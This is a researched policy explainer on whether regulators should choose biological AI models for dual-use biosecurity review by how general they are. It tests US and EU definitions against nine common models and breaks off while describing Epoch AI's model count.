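# The overbreadth objection to reviewing biological AI models by how general they are

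## What is a breadth trigger, and why is it called overbroad?

The overbreadth objection is an argument in biosecurity policy, the field that tries to prevent biological research and technology from causing large-scale harm, by accident or on purpose. The objection is to governments choosing which AI models to check for danger based on how many different biological tasks the models can perform. Critics argue that such a rule would cover most of the models biologists rely on in ordinary work, nearly all of them harmless, and that reviewers would run out of time before reaching the few dangerous ones.

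Developers train biological AI models mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, molecular structures and laboratory measurements, rather than on the human text used to train chatbots. Most of the dispute is about three families of these models.

### The models and what laboratories do with them

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write the twenty common kinds as letters, so a protein can be written as a string of text. A *protein language model* learns from these strings roughly as a chatbot learns from sentences. Developers hide some of the letters in millions of natural sequences and train the model to predict them from the rest. The features it learns are also useful for other tasks. For example, a laboratory that wants an enzyme to survive higher temperatures can use ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta, to rank thousands of possible mutations, and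 then make only the top few dozen.

A *structure predictor* predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 takes a file containing the sequence and returns the positions of the protein's atoms, along with confidence scores (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024, *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*). Biologists use a predicted structure to see, for instance, which parts of a protein lie on its surface, before they plan an experiment around those parts.

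A *sequence-to-function model* predicts what a stretch of DNA, RNA or protein does. AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, predicts how strongly a cell will express a gene given the DNA around it, among other things. A genetics group might use it to narrow hundreds of variants in a patient's genome to the few most likely to disrupt a gene.

Some models fit more than one family. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 accepts sequence, structure or keywords about function and can produce the others. Evo 2, trained on DNA, predicts the function of sequences and can also design genomes as large as a bacterium's, according to Lu and Lewis's 2025 article *Governance strategies for biological AI*.

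Models like these are often *foundation models*, which a developer trains once on broad data and many other people then adapt to many tasks. People usually adapt them by *fine-tuning*, or training them further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A group with a few hundred measurements of its own enzyme can fine-tune a large protein model that it could not afford to build. To do this, it needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. If the developer publishes them, the model has *open weights*, and anyone can run or change it.

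Biologists value openness highly. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a server that limited users to 10 submissions a day. Academics protested strongly enough that the company later released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights. This history comes from *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a comment by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a public-private partnership of engineers and biologists.

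Publishing a model's weights also limits what its developer's own precautions can achieve. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Within weeks of the weights being published, other scientists had fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were from a benign family. *AI and biosecurity*, a policy article by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues published in *Science* in August 2024, still concluded from the case that oversight has to allow for what happens to a model after release.

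*Dual-use review* is a formal check of whether others could misuse a piece of work to cause serious harm, made before anyone funds, does or releases the work. "Dual-use" means that the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends. Governments developed this kind of review for laboratory experiments, and in the United States it has applied to only a tiny fraction of life-sciences research. It is an open question which AI models, if any, should go through a similar review.

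### The trigger

Every review system needs a trigger, the condition that makes a case subject to review. A *breadth trigger* applies to a model because people can use it for many different biological tasks. A compute trigger depends on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A data trigger depends on the training data, such as measurements that link a virus's genes to how well it spreads. A capability trigger depends on tests showing that the model has a *capability of concern*, a specific ability that regulators have named in advance as dangerous.

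There is a decent case for looking at breadth. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute the danger to the "general-purpose nature" of these models. A model that can design a harmless viral shell to carry gene therapy could, they argue, also help design a more harmful virus that evades vaccine immunity. A generalist model can also end up in uses that its developer never had in mind, as happened with Evo. Breadth is fairly easy for outsiders to assess, because a regulator can list the tasks in a developer's own paper without running hazardous tests. Capability triggers are harder to use, as EBRC acknowledges even though it favours them. Someone has to predict which abilities will turn out harmful, and publishing a list of those abilities could help an attacker.

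Breadth is also what makes a foundation model useful. A laboratory can use ESM-2 for enzymes one month and antibodies the next because the same learned features serve both. A rule that treats breadth as a warning sign will therefore tend to select the models with the most users, regardless of what those users do with them.

### The argument, premise by premise

*Overbreadth* is the fault of a rule that covers many cases which do not pose the harm it is meant to prevent. Applied to a breadth trigger, the objection runs like this:

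1. The wording of the rule would catch most of the biological models that people routinely use.
2. Most of those models pose little risk.
3. Reviewers' time and developers' time are scarce.
4. So the rule would cost more, in safety as well as in science, than it would gain.

A broader rule could reduce safety if it catches more models than reviewers can examine properly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rule catches 200 models, four of them dangerous, and reviewers can properly examine only 50. If they choose the 50 at random, they will examine one dangerous model on average. Now suppose a narrower rule catches 40 models, including three of the four dangerous ones. The same reviewers can examine all 40, so they examine three dangerous models instead of one, even though the rule misses the fourth.

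The argument in this example assumes that the narrow rule would catch most of the dangerous models, which nobody can be sure of in advance. It also assumes that reviewers can't sort the 200 models quickly. If a short form and an hour's reading could reduce the pile to 50 likely cases (a first sorting called *triage*), the narrow rule would lose most of its advantage. The number of models alone doesn't decide which rule is better. With enough reviewers, a rule that caught 200 would mean more work than one that caught 40, but the extra work might be worthwhile if a single dangerous model could contribute to a pandemic.

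Each premise needs different evidence. Testing whether the wording catches most models partly means comparing the text of a rule with the models in common use. The result depends heavily on who decides what counts as a separate task, since predicting the stability of an enzyme and of an antibody could be two tasks or one. Figures on downloads and users would then show how much everyday work falls under the rule.

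Evidence on risk would come from testing the models for capabilities of concern and comparing the results with what a competent person could do without them. Very little such testing had been done in 2024. Curtis and colleagues found four cases in which developers had assessed their own biological models for misuse or taken precautions: Evo, AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Protein Set Transformer, a virus-genome model from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Their methods differed. None of the developers had checked the results in a laboratory, which would be expensive and possibly dangerous, and Curtis and colleagues knew of none who had decided in advance what result would oblige them to act. Bloomfield and colleagues expected testing to show that the models of that time did not pose substantial risk, but added that this could change. So the premise that most models are low-risk has rested largely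 on expert judgement about models that are now more than two years old. That judgement may well be right, but a defender of the breadth trigger can fairly reply that thin testing is a reason to look at more models.

Narrow models can be dangerous too. Lu and Lewis retell the case of MegaSyn, a program that searches for drug molecules and normally penalises toxicity. When its makers reversed that setting to reward toxicity, it generated more than 40,000 candidate poisons. MegaSyn is a chemical model with one job, so a test of how many biological tasks a model can do would have missed it. A rule can therefore cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones, and more cases like this would make breadth look like a weaker sign of danger.

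Scarcity depends on how many hours a review takes, how many people are qualified to do one, and what the paperwork costs a small laboratory. Early indications favour the objectors. EBRC and Curtis and colleagues both report that biological models do not share a common format for inputs and outputs, so an evaluation built for one often cannot be run on the next. Curtis and colleagues add that small academic groups may lack the means to control who uses their models. If a rule required such control, they warn, a group might withdraw its model, leaving nobody able to use it.

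### Who makes the objection

In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to handle the risks of chemical and biological AI models. Its notice, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), covered any model that helps to analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions, which is practically the whole field. The notice was only a request for comment, so the definition created no duties. But it gave people a specific definition to worry about, and the replies contain many of the clearest statements of the objection.

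Protein designers made the overbreadth objection most directly. Curtis and colleagues wrote as members of the community around Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 academic and private laboratories that develops software for predicting and designing proteins. They argued that evaluations should focus narrowly on the models most likely to confer dangerous traits, because trying to evaluate every model would be "both impractical and unnecessary". They also worried that even non-binding guidance can steer funding and set precedents.

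These people would have to fill in the forms, so a reader may discount their view a little. Their survey of colleagues got at most 54 responses to any question, about three quarters of them during a conference in Denmark. Respondents were widely divided on whether safety concerns ever justify limiting access to protein design tools, but most doubted the reasons developers had given for past limits. The survey did not ask about breadth triggers, so it is better evidence of distrust in the community than of a settled position on this rule.

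The objection has more weight coming from people who want regulation. Bloomfield and colleagues called for mandatory rules that would let a federal agency evaluate certain models before release and impose safety measures on private companies and universities. But they wanted the rules to cover only a narrow class of models, defined by computing power and sensitive data, because they thought trying to control "a vast swath of AI research" would probably do more harm than good. Three of them had also worked on Evo, but several others came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has worked on biosecurity for 25 years and has no obvious reason to go easy on developers.

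The centre took the same line in its own reply to NIST. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) accepted most of NIST's definition and even proposed to widen it, by striking out the word "novel", on the ground that nobody can easily tell when a model's output is truly new. It then observed that the definition "captures a broad swath of AI models", many of which could not enable harm on the scale of a pandemic, and urged the institute to issue guidance on which ones need safety measures. The two steps fit together. A wide definition of the subject does little damage so long as being inside it does not, by itself, set off a review. (The overlap in personnel means that this reply and the *Science* article should count as one voice rather than two.)

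Batalis and Venkatram (2024) of Georgetown University, in *RFI Response*, doubted that asking whether a model could produce something harmful was informative, because "every chem-bio AI model fits the definition". Their example is a model that makes proteins more stable. The physics of stability is the same for a research protein, a medicine and a toxin, so a model that can improve the first two can improve the third. This supports the objection, since it suggests that a loosely worded test will cover almost every model. It also complicates the objection. If even a specialised stability model has a harmful use, "most models pose little risk" must mean that most models add little to what a malicious person could already do, not that they are incapable of harm.

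The large AI companies have said less about overbreadth than one might expect. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit that works on the safety of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) dealt mainly with what happens when chatbots and biological models are used together, and did not raise overbreadth. In mid-2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Such screening would apply when someone orders physical DNA and would not cover the biological models themselves.

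### Does anyone defend the rule?

Few people, if any, appear to defend a rule that uses breadth alone. Bloomfield and colleagues would use compute and data as triggers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would have models reviewed if their developers claim a capability of concern, if they exceed a compute threshold, or if their training data is highly sensitive. EBRC wants the government to define capability thresholds first, then have a panel of AI and biosecurity experts review proposals for publicly funded models that could meet them. Curtis and colleagues want evaluators to concentrate on the capabilities with the greatest potential for harm.

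A footnote in the Johns Hopkins reply comes closest of any of them to a breadth trigger. In it, the centre suggests that "frontier model" in biology could mean one that is "applicable to a wide range of biological tasks" and outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The second condition would exclude most of the models laboratories routinely use, since those have been in wide use for years and a frontier model would have to outperform them. The centre was only explaining the term and did not propose reviewing every model that fit the description.

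In its pure form, the objection is to using breadth alone to trigger review. Hardly anyone supports doing that, and Bloomfield and colleagues had already rejected it. The objection is still relevant when rule-makers use breadth as one criterion among several, but it then concerns how much the other criteria narrow the result. It is also relevant when breadth is part of a definition, as in the European Union's AI Act, which makes generality part of what counts as a general-purpose model.

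### The position in the United States at the end of 2026

American policy has so far taken a different approach. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced the dual-use research policy of 2024. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent such as a virus more harmful in one of several listed ways and that could have serious consequences for society. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if that research builds models or uses them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". This exception covers research in listed countries and research outside the United States by listed institutions or people.

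The policy treats designing a virus differently from making one. A team may use a model to work out how a virus could escape immunity, but if it then applies for a federal grant to build that virus, the policy applies in full, with new review bodies to examine the doubtful cases. Computational groups still have some formal duties. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-sciences research, and it requires institutions that take federal money to compare all such research with its definitions. On a plain reading, a federally funded group that trains protein models still has to make that comparison and attest to the result. It attests to whether the project would make an agent more dangerous, regardless of how versatile the model is. Departments have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, which could make this clearer.

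For AI itself, the policy directs the White House science office to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The text gives the group no power to review a model or delay its release.

A second policy, on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, followed on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its rules. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not bind privately funded laboratories. Its duties fall on suppliers and their customers and, according to the Congressional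 Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), "not necessarily" on developers of biological design tools.

That briefing, updated on 16 November, found that Congress had passed no law giving an agency broad authority over AI in biology. The bills it lists would have NIST write standards for biological datasets and build evaluation tools, or require the next biodefense threat assessment to consider the risks of engineering biology. A breadth trigger in the United States would therefore require a new statute or a change in executive policy, and the July policy is due for review within four years.

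## Which everyday models would the wording catch?

The objection's first premise is that a breadth trigger would catch most of the models biologists routinely use. That depends on the trigger's exact wording, and four existing definitions are close enough to a breadth trigger to test. The US AI Safety Institute defined chemical and biological AI models in its 2024 request for comment. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined "dual-use foundation models". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested a definition of "frontier model" in biology. The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose models, and its definition is the only one of the four in force today.

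Nine models are a fair sample of what laboratories run. ESM-2, ESM3, AlphaFold 2, AlphaGenome and Evo 2 have already come up. AlphaFold 3 extends structure prediction from proteins to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, generates protein backbones, the folded outlines of new proteins without their amino acids. ProteinMPNN, from the same university, takes a backbone and proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into it. Protein designers often chain such tools, using RFdiffusion to generate a backbone, ProteinMPNN to propose a sequence for it, and AlphaFold 2 to predict whether the sequence will fold into that shape.

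The ninth is RFdiffusion3, the newest of the group, released in December 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes it as a single open-source tool that does jobs which used to need separate specialised models and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor.

### The AI Safety Institute's definition

The institute's definition covers any model that "can aid in the analysis, prediction, or generation" of a novel sequence, structure or function. A model needs to help with only one of the three activities, for only one of the three kinds of object. The institute's examples, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security quoted in its reply, range from foundation models and protein design tools to genome assembly software, which pieces short stretches of DNA together into a whole genome.

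The definition covers all nine models. The word "novel" doesn't exclude a structure predictor that someone runs on a well-known protein, because the definition depends on what a model *can* do, and AlphaFold 2 can also take a sequence that nobody has seen before.

This is the best evidence for the first premise, even though the definition has nothing to do with breadth. ProteinMPNN performs one task and qualifies as easily as ESM3, which performs several. As a trigger for review, the wording would be overbroad because it describes a subject area. A rule that did select for breadth could be much narrower.

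### Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its definition is still the clearest American attempt to join breadth to other conditions. A dual-use foundation model had to meet all of them at once:

- Its developer trained it on "broad data", generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels, as when a model predicts hidden amino acids.
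- It had "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It was "applicable across a wide range of contexts".
- It performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or to public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so. One of the order's examples was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or use biological weapons.

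Most everyday models are too small to be covered. AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3, RFdiffusion, RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN and AlphaGenome each have fewer than a billion parameters. Only the largest versions of ESM-2 (15 billion parameters), Evo 2 (40 billion) and ESM3 (98 billion) are large enough to be covered.

For those three, the answer depends partly on what "broad data" means. A biologist would call a collection of proteins from across the tree of life broad, but someone used to chatbots, which learn from much of the public internet, might call it narrow. The condition about danger is no easier to apply. When outsiders fine-tuned the first Evo on viruses that infect humans, they showed that such a model can be modified quickly but not that the result was good at anything dangerous, and the order required both.

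In practice, the reporting requirement never depended on how many tasks a model could perform. The order left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models had to be reported, and set an interim test until then. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, explains that under this test developers had to report a model trained on primarily biological sequence data if the training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI found that the protein language model xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, while ESM-2 was below it.

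### The Johns Hopkins "frontier" model

The Johns Hopkins footnote adapts a definition that the Frontier Model Forum wrote for general-purpose AI. To meet it, a model must perform a wide range of biological tasks and outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

The performance condition rules out ESM-2 and AlphaFold 2, which newer models have overtaken, and it makes the list change constantly. The centre applied the term to ESM3 in December 2024, and two years later it is uncertain whether ESM3 still leads. The 12-month condition also creates a lag, so RFdiffusion3 could not count against an older design tool until December 2026, however much better it was.

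A harder problem is deciding which tasks a model has to lead on. ESM3's developers tested it on ProteinGym, a benchmark built from laboratory experiments that measure how mutations change what a protein does. Researchers judge AlphaFold 3 by how closely its predicted structures match real ones. No single benchmark covers both models, so "all other models" has to mean all other models of some kind, and whoever defines the kinds decides which models are at the frontier. If the kinds are narrow, a dozen models will each lead their own. The wording would then have to rely mostly on its condition about range to exclude models, which brings back the question of what counts as a wide range.

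### The EU's general-purpose models

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of a variety of other systems or applications. The Act does not define generality, and its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, clarify the term only a little. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

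In July 2025 the European Commission tried to give developers a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It considered a list of qualifying tasks but decided that such a list was not feasible. Paragraph 17 instead sets an "indicative criterion": the model was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP, and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

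Training a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute, so the figure follows from recital 98. The Commission proposed a lower figure in its public consultation, but raised it after noticing that several of its examples below 10^23 FLOP were research models from academic groups and non-profits. It thought these were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The drafters were evidently considering a form of the overbreadth objection, though for language models.

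The Commission explains the emphasis on language in paragraph 19. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities".

Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a system that transcribes speech, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission gives several examples of models that fall outside the definition, including models for playing chess, upscaling images and modelling weather. It gives no example of a model that fails the criterion in paragraph 17 but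 qualifies under paragraph 20.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that do not comply with the Act, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes.

The Act's duties for these models fall on a model's *provider*, usually its developer, and not on a laboratory that merely uses it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a question-and-answer page that predates the guidelines, defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market. A developer based outside the EU still counts, as does one that gives the model away as part of a commercial activity. It is less clear how this applies to a university that posts a model's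 weights online, as the makers of ProteinMPNN did. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in research or prototyping before release.

The EU rule is unlikely to affect groups that fine-tune a model. They become providers only if their extra training uses more than a third of the original model's compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A third of the compute used to train the largest ESM3 model is more than Meta used to train ESM-2 from scratch. Fine-tuning on a few hundred enzyme measurements would take far less.

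### Does ESM3 qualify?

On a first reading of paragraph 17, no biological model in the sample is general-purpose, because none generates text or speech. But Melissa Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025) that the largest ESM3 model could qualify in either of two ways.

One way the wording could catch a biological model is through the word "language". ESM3-large took about 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold, and it generates protein sequences. Hopkins compares these to sentences, because different combinations of amino acids have different meanings. She notes that paragraph 17 does not specify *human* language. The phrase "natural language" appears in the Commission's examples, which are not a complete list. A footnote to the guidelines, which she does not use, also lends her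 reading some support, because it counts computer code as text and code is not a natural language either.

The other way is through paragraph 20. Hopkins argues that even if "language" means human language, ESM3 has the three abilities that the Commission associates with generality. It communicates in protein sequences, stores a great deal of biological knowledge, and reasons across sequence, structure and function. She adds that biological models work well in chains, where one model's output, such as a viral genome, becomes the next model's input. The Commission accepts that image generators may count as general-purpose despite their narrower abilities, because their output is flexible. Hopkins thinks that narrow biological models with flexible outputs should receive the same treatment.

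Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) share her aim but give the most careful reading against her. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, they set out to show that ESM3's developers ought to have duties under the Act, but concluded that the developers probably have none as things stand. They argue that the reasons in paragraph 19 only make sense for human language, since the paragraph refers to speech and to using language to communicate and reason. They also note that the Commission excludes models of "physical systems", and even a music generator that produces sung lyrics if that is all it can do. It is hard to see how a model with no command of human language could qualify when one with a narrow command does not.

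The language argument looks weak after this. A protein sequence can't express a question or an instruction, and paragraph 19 makes clear that language matters because of this sort of ability. The paragraph 20 argument is stronger. The Commission's physical-systems example excludes a model if it can only do a narrow set of tasks, which leaves open whether ESM3's tasks are narrow. Qureshi and colleagues list five: generating new sequences, predicting structures, finding a sequence to fit a structure, annotating function, and designing proteins step by step. That range is wide for a protein model but very narrow compared with a chatbot's, and the Act does not specify which comparison to make.

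Other official texts offer some support to both sides. Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, and one of them gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. The legislators can't have thought that handling such sequences was irrelevant, though they may have been picturing a chatbot that also reads DNA. In the page of questions and answers from before the guidelines, the European Commission wrote that a single modality can be enough if it is flexible, and that a model tuned for "tasks in a specific domain" may still be general. The second remark most naturally describes a broad model that someone has since specialised, such as a chatbot tuned for legal work. ESM3 was never broad in that sense, so the remark helps Hopkins less than it seems to.

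*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a method that would be much less likely to class ESM3 as general-purpose. It would measure generality across four kinds of thinking: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Scores would depend partly on comparison with human performance. ESM3 cannot read a comprehension question, so it would be hard even to test. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

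It also matters which ESM3 is at issue. Hopkins writes about the 98-billion-parameter version, which users can reach only through the developer's servers. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which anyone can download, and give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure can't be right for the small model. A common rule of thumb estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the units of training data. With their figure of 771 billion tokens, this gives:

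6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 15 times below the threshold. The same calculation for the 98-billion-parameter model gives about 4.5 × 10^23, which is over the threshold and compatible with Hopkins's figure if the developers trained on some of the data more than once. So even if proteins counted as a language, the criterion would catch only the larger ESM3 model, which stays on its developer's servers. Catching the version with open weights would require paragraph 20.

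Under the argument from combination, a narrow model counts as general if its output feeds other models. RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold 2 would then all count, because designers normally feed the output of one into another. Paragraph 20 has no compute threshold to limit how many models this covers. Hopkins wrote that only the most powerful models would face the strictest requirements, and the Act's systemic-risk tier supports this. But her argument from combination would still bring a large share of everyday tools into the lower tier.

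### What the Commission has written since

Hopkins asked the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to settle the matter in general guidance instead of case by case. Its later publications have not done so. The European Commission's FAQ, as of April 2026, repeats the paragraph 17 criterion and the exceptions without mentioning biological models. Its wording is slightly less encouraging for Hopkins, because it describes the inclusive exception as one for models below the compute threshold and does not mention models that lack language. But the FAQ only summarizes the guidelines, so little can be inferred from this difference.

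*European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, says a newer FAQ covers definitions, compute thresholds and fine-tuning. The summary does not mention biology. It reports that the AI Office has worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. A developer of a large biological model could therefore get an answer privately long before a court ruled. Mayer Brown was still giving clients the 10^23 figure at the end of July 2026.

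*Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the AI Act relies on methods for evaluating biological foundation models that nobody has yet developed. It also describes biology much as Hopkins does, with an "amino acid alphabet" and a grammar of folding. The report does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and a metaphor in a scientific survey is poor evidence of what a legal guideline means, but it does show that comparing biology to language is normal among people who study these models.

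### The nine models under the four wordings

The table applies each definition to the model as its developer released it. In the EU column, "not caught" means that a model does not meet the criterion in paragraph 17, even if proteins and DNA count as language, and that it has only a weak claim to exceptional generality.

| Model | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Executive Order 14110 | Johns Hopkins "frontier" | EU AI Act and guidelines |
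|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Caught | Unclear for the largest version: 15 billion parameters may not be "tens of billions". Smaller versions not caught | Not caught | Unclear: versions above a billion parameters fit recital 98 but fall short of 10^23 FLOP |
| ESM3 | Caught | Unclear for the largest version: proteins may not be "broad data", and its skill at dangerous tasks is uncertain. Smaller versions not caught | Unclear: frontier in 2024, but newer models may have passed it | Unclear: depends on whether breadth within biology is enough and, for the largest version, on the meaning of "language" |
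| AlphaFold 2 | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| AlphaFold 3 | Caught | Not caught | Unclear: one task, unless each kind of molecule counts separately | Not caught |
| RFdiffusion | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| ProteinMPNN | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| AlphaGenome | Caught | Not caught | Unclear: makes many kinds of prediction, but all from DNA | Not caught |
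| Evo 2 | Caught | Unclear for the largest version: DNA may not be "broad data", and nobody has settled how easily it could become dangerous | Unclear: broad, but no shared benchmark ranks it against specialist models | Unclear: same questions as the largest ESM3 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Caught | Not caught | Unclear: several design jobs in one tool may not amount to a "wide range" | Not caught |

The AI Safety Institute's wording catches all of these models, while none of the other three definitions catches any for certain. On this evidence, the objection's first premise is true of a definition that nobody proposed as a trigger, but unproven for the definitions that mention breadth. The objectors could fairly reply that the other three avoid the objection only because of their extra conditions, such as size, performance or human language. To test this, we need to look at what "broad" would catch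 by itself.

### Three meanings of "broad"

AlphaFold 2 performs one task, but biologists use the structures it predicts to look for drug targets, plan experiments, interpret mutations and check new designs. Without further training, ESM-2 does little except fill in hidden amino acids and score how plausible a sequence looks, but with some it can predict a wide range of protein properties. Either model is broad or narrow depending on whether a rule counts the tasks a model performs, the uses it serves or the things people can adapt it to do.

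| If "broad" refers to | Broad | Arguable | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the released model performs | ESM3, Evo 2 | AlphaFold 3, AlphaGenome, RFdiffusion3 | ESM-2, AlphaFold 2, RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN |
| Uses it serves | All nine | None | None |
| What others can adapt it to do | ESM-2, ESM3 (open version), Evo 2, AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3, AlphaGenome, RFdiffusion, RFdiffusion3 | ProteinMPNN |

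Counting tasks gives the shortest list, with only two of the nine models clearly included, so the objection's first premise fails on this measure. The arguable cases arise because it is hard to say where one task ends and another begins. AlphaGenome takes in a stretch of DNA and returns thousands of predicted measurements, on gene expression and much else, which could be one task or many. RFdiffusion3 may count as broad because its developers merged jobs that used to need separate models. A laboratory that kept the same abilities in three separate programs would escape the rule, which would give developers a reason to split models up to avoid review.

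If generality means having many uses, the premise is almost automatically true, because the models most people rely on are the ones with many uses. But reviews before release ought not to use this reading, because nobody knows how many uses a model will have until other people start using it. DeepMind could say in advance that AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures, but not everything biologists would do with them.

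Adaptability falls between the two, and developers have adapted past models to very different tasks. Epoch AI notes that developers turned protein language models into structure predictors such as ESMFold, which is based on ESM-2. Others turned AlphaFold 2 into AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a change of one amino acid will disrupt a human protein. RFdiffusion's developers made it by fine-tuning RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor, to generate new protein backbones, a use that a reviewer would have missed by classifying RoseTTAFold by its original task.

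A rule based on adaptability needs a limit on effort, since enough retraining will turn any model into any other. The executive order's limit was the word "easily". A regulator could borrow a firmer limit from the EU, where retraining a model makes someone a new provider only if it uses at least a third of the original compute. Adaptability also depends on access. Outsiders can fine-tune the small ESM3 much more freely than the large one because they can download only the small one. The less capable version could therefore count as broader, and a developer could make a model legally narrower by keeping its weights private.

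It is hard to say how many models that would affect, because the figures on openness conflict. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the vast majority of the biological sequence models in its database had code and weights free to download. Ruiz Serra and colleagues surveyed a wider range of biological models in 2026 and found that developers had disclosed neither weights nor training code for nearly half of them.

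The existing definitions mix these meanings. The Johns Hopkins footnote's phrase "a wide range of biological tasks" most naturally refers to what a model does. The executive order's "wide range of contexts" is closer to what a model is used for, while its clause on easy modification is about how adaptable the model is. The EU requires both a range of tasks and a variety of downstream applications. AlphaFold 2 easily meets the applications requirement but not the tasks requirement, so a reader who noticed only the first would think the Act covers far more models than it does.

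A drafter who wanted to avoid overbreadth would count only the tasks a model performs without adaptation, but that would leave out the best-known warning about these models, the fine-tuning of Evo on human viruses. A rule that covered that case would have to count what others can adapt a model to do, and it would then also cover ESM-2 and AlphaFold 2, two of the models the objectors most want to leave alone.

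## How many models would be covered?

Nine well-known models are too few to show how much of the field a breadth trigger would reach. There have been two attempts to count the field. In September 2025, RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published their Global Risk Index. They found more than 1,100 AI tools for biology and rated 57 of them for how much they could help someone cause harm. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 AI models in biology, intended to cover those released since September 2024.

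Epoch AI sorted its models into categories, including one for general-purpose models, which allows a rough estimate of how many models a breadth trigger would cover. Neither group set out to measure this.

### How the two groups counted

Epoch AI searched two large indexes of scientific papers and a chemistry preprint server, and found about 34,000 candidates. It then used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label each paper "yes", "no" or "maybe" according to whether its title and abstract described the training of a relevant model. Papers labeled "yes" or "maybe" were screened again using their full text. For those that passed, another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, recorded each biological model's name, category, training data and other details. Researchers reviewed 72 "notable" models by hand, chosen for reasons such as having more than 100 citations or being published in *Nature* or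 *Science*. They also checked every entry that reported a safeguard against misuse, but otherwise relied on AI for the remaining 1,124 models.

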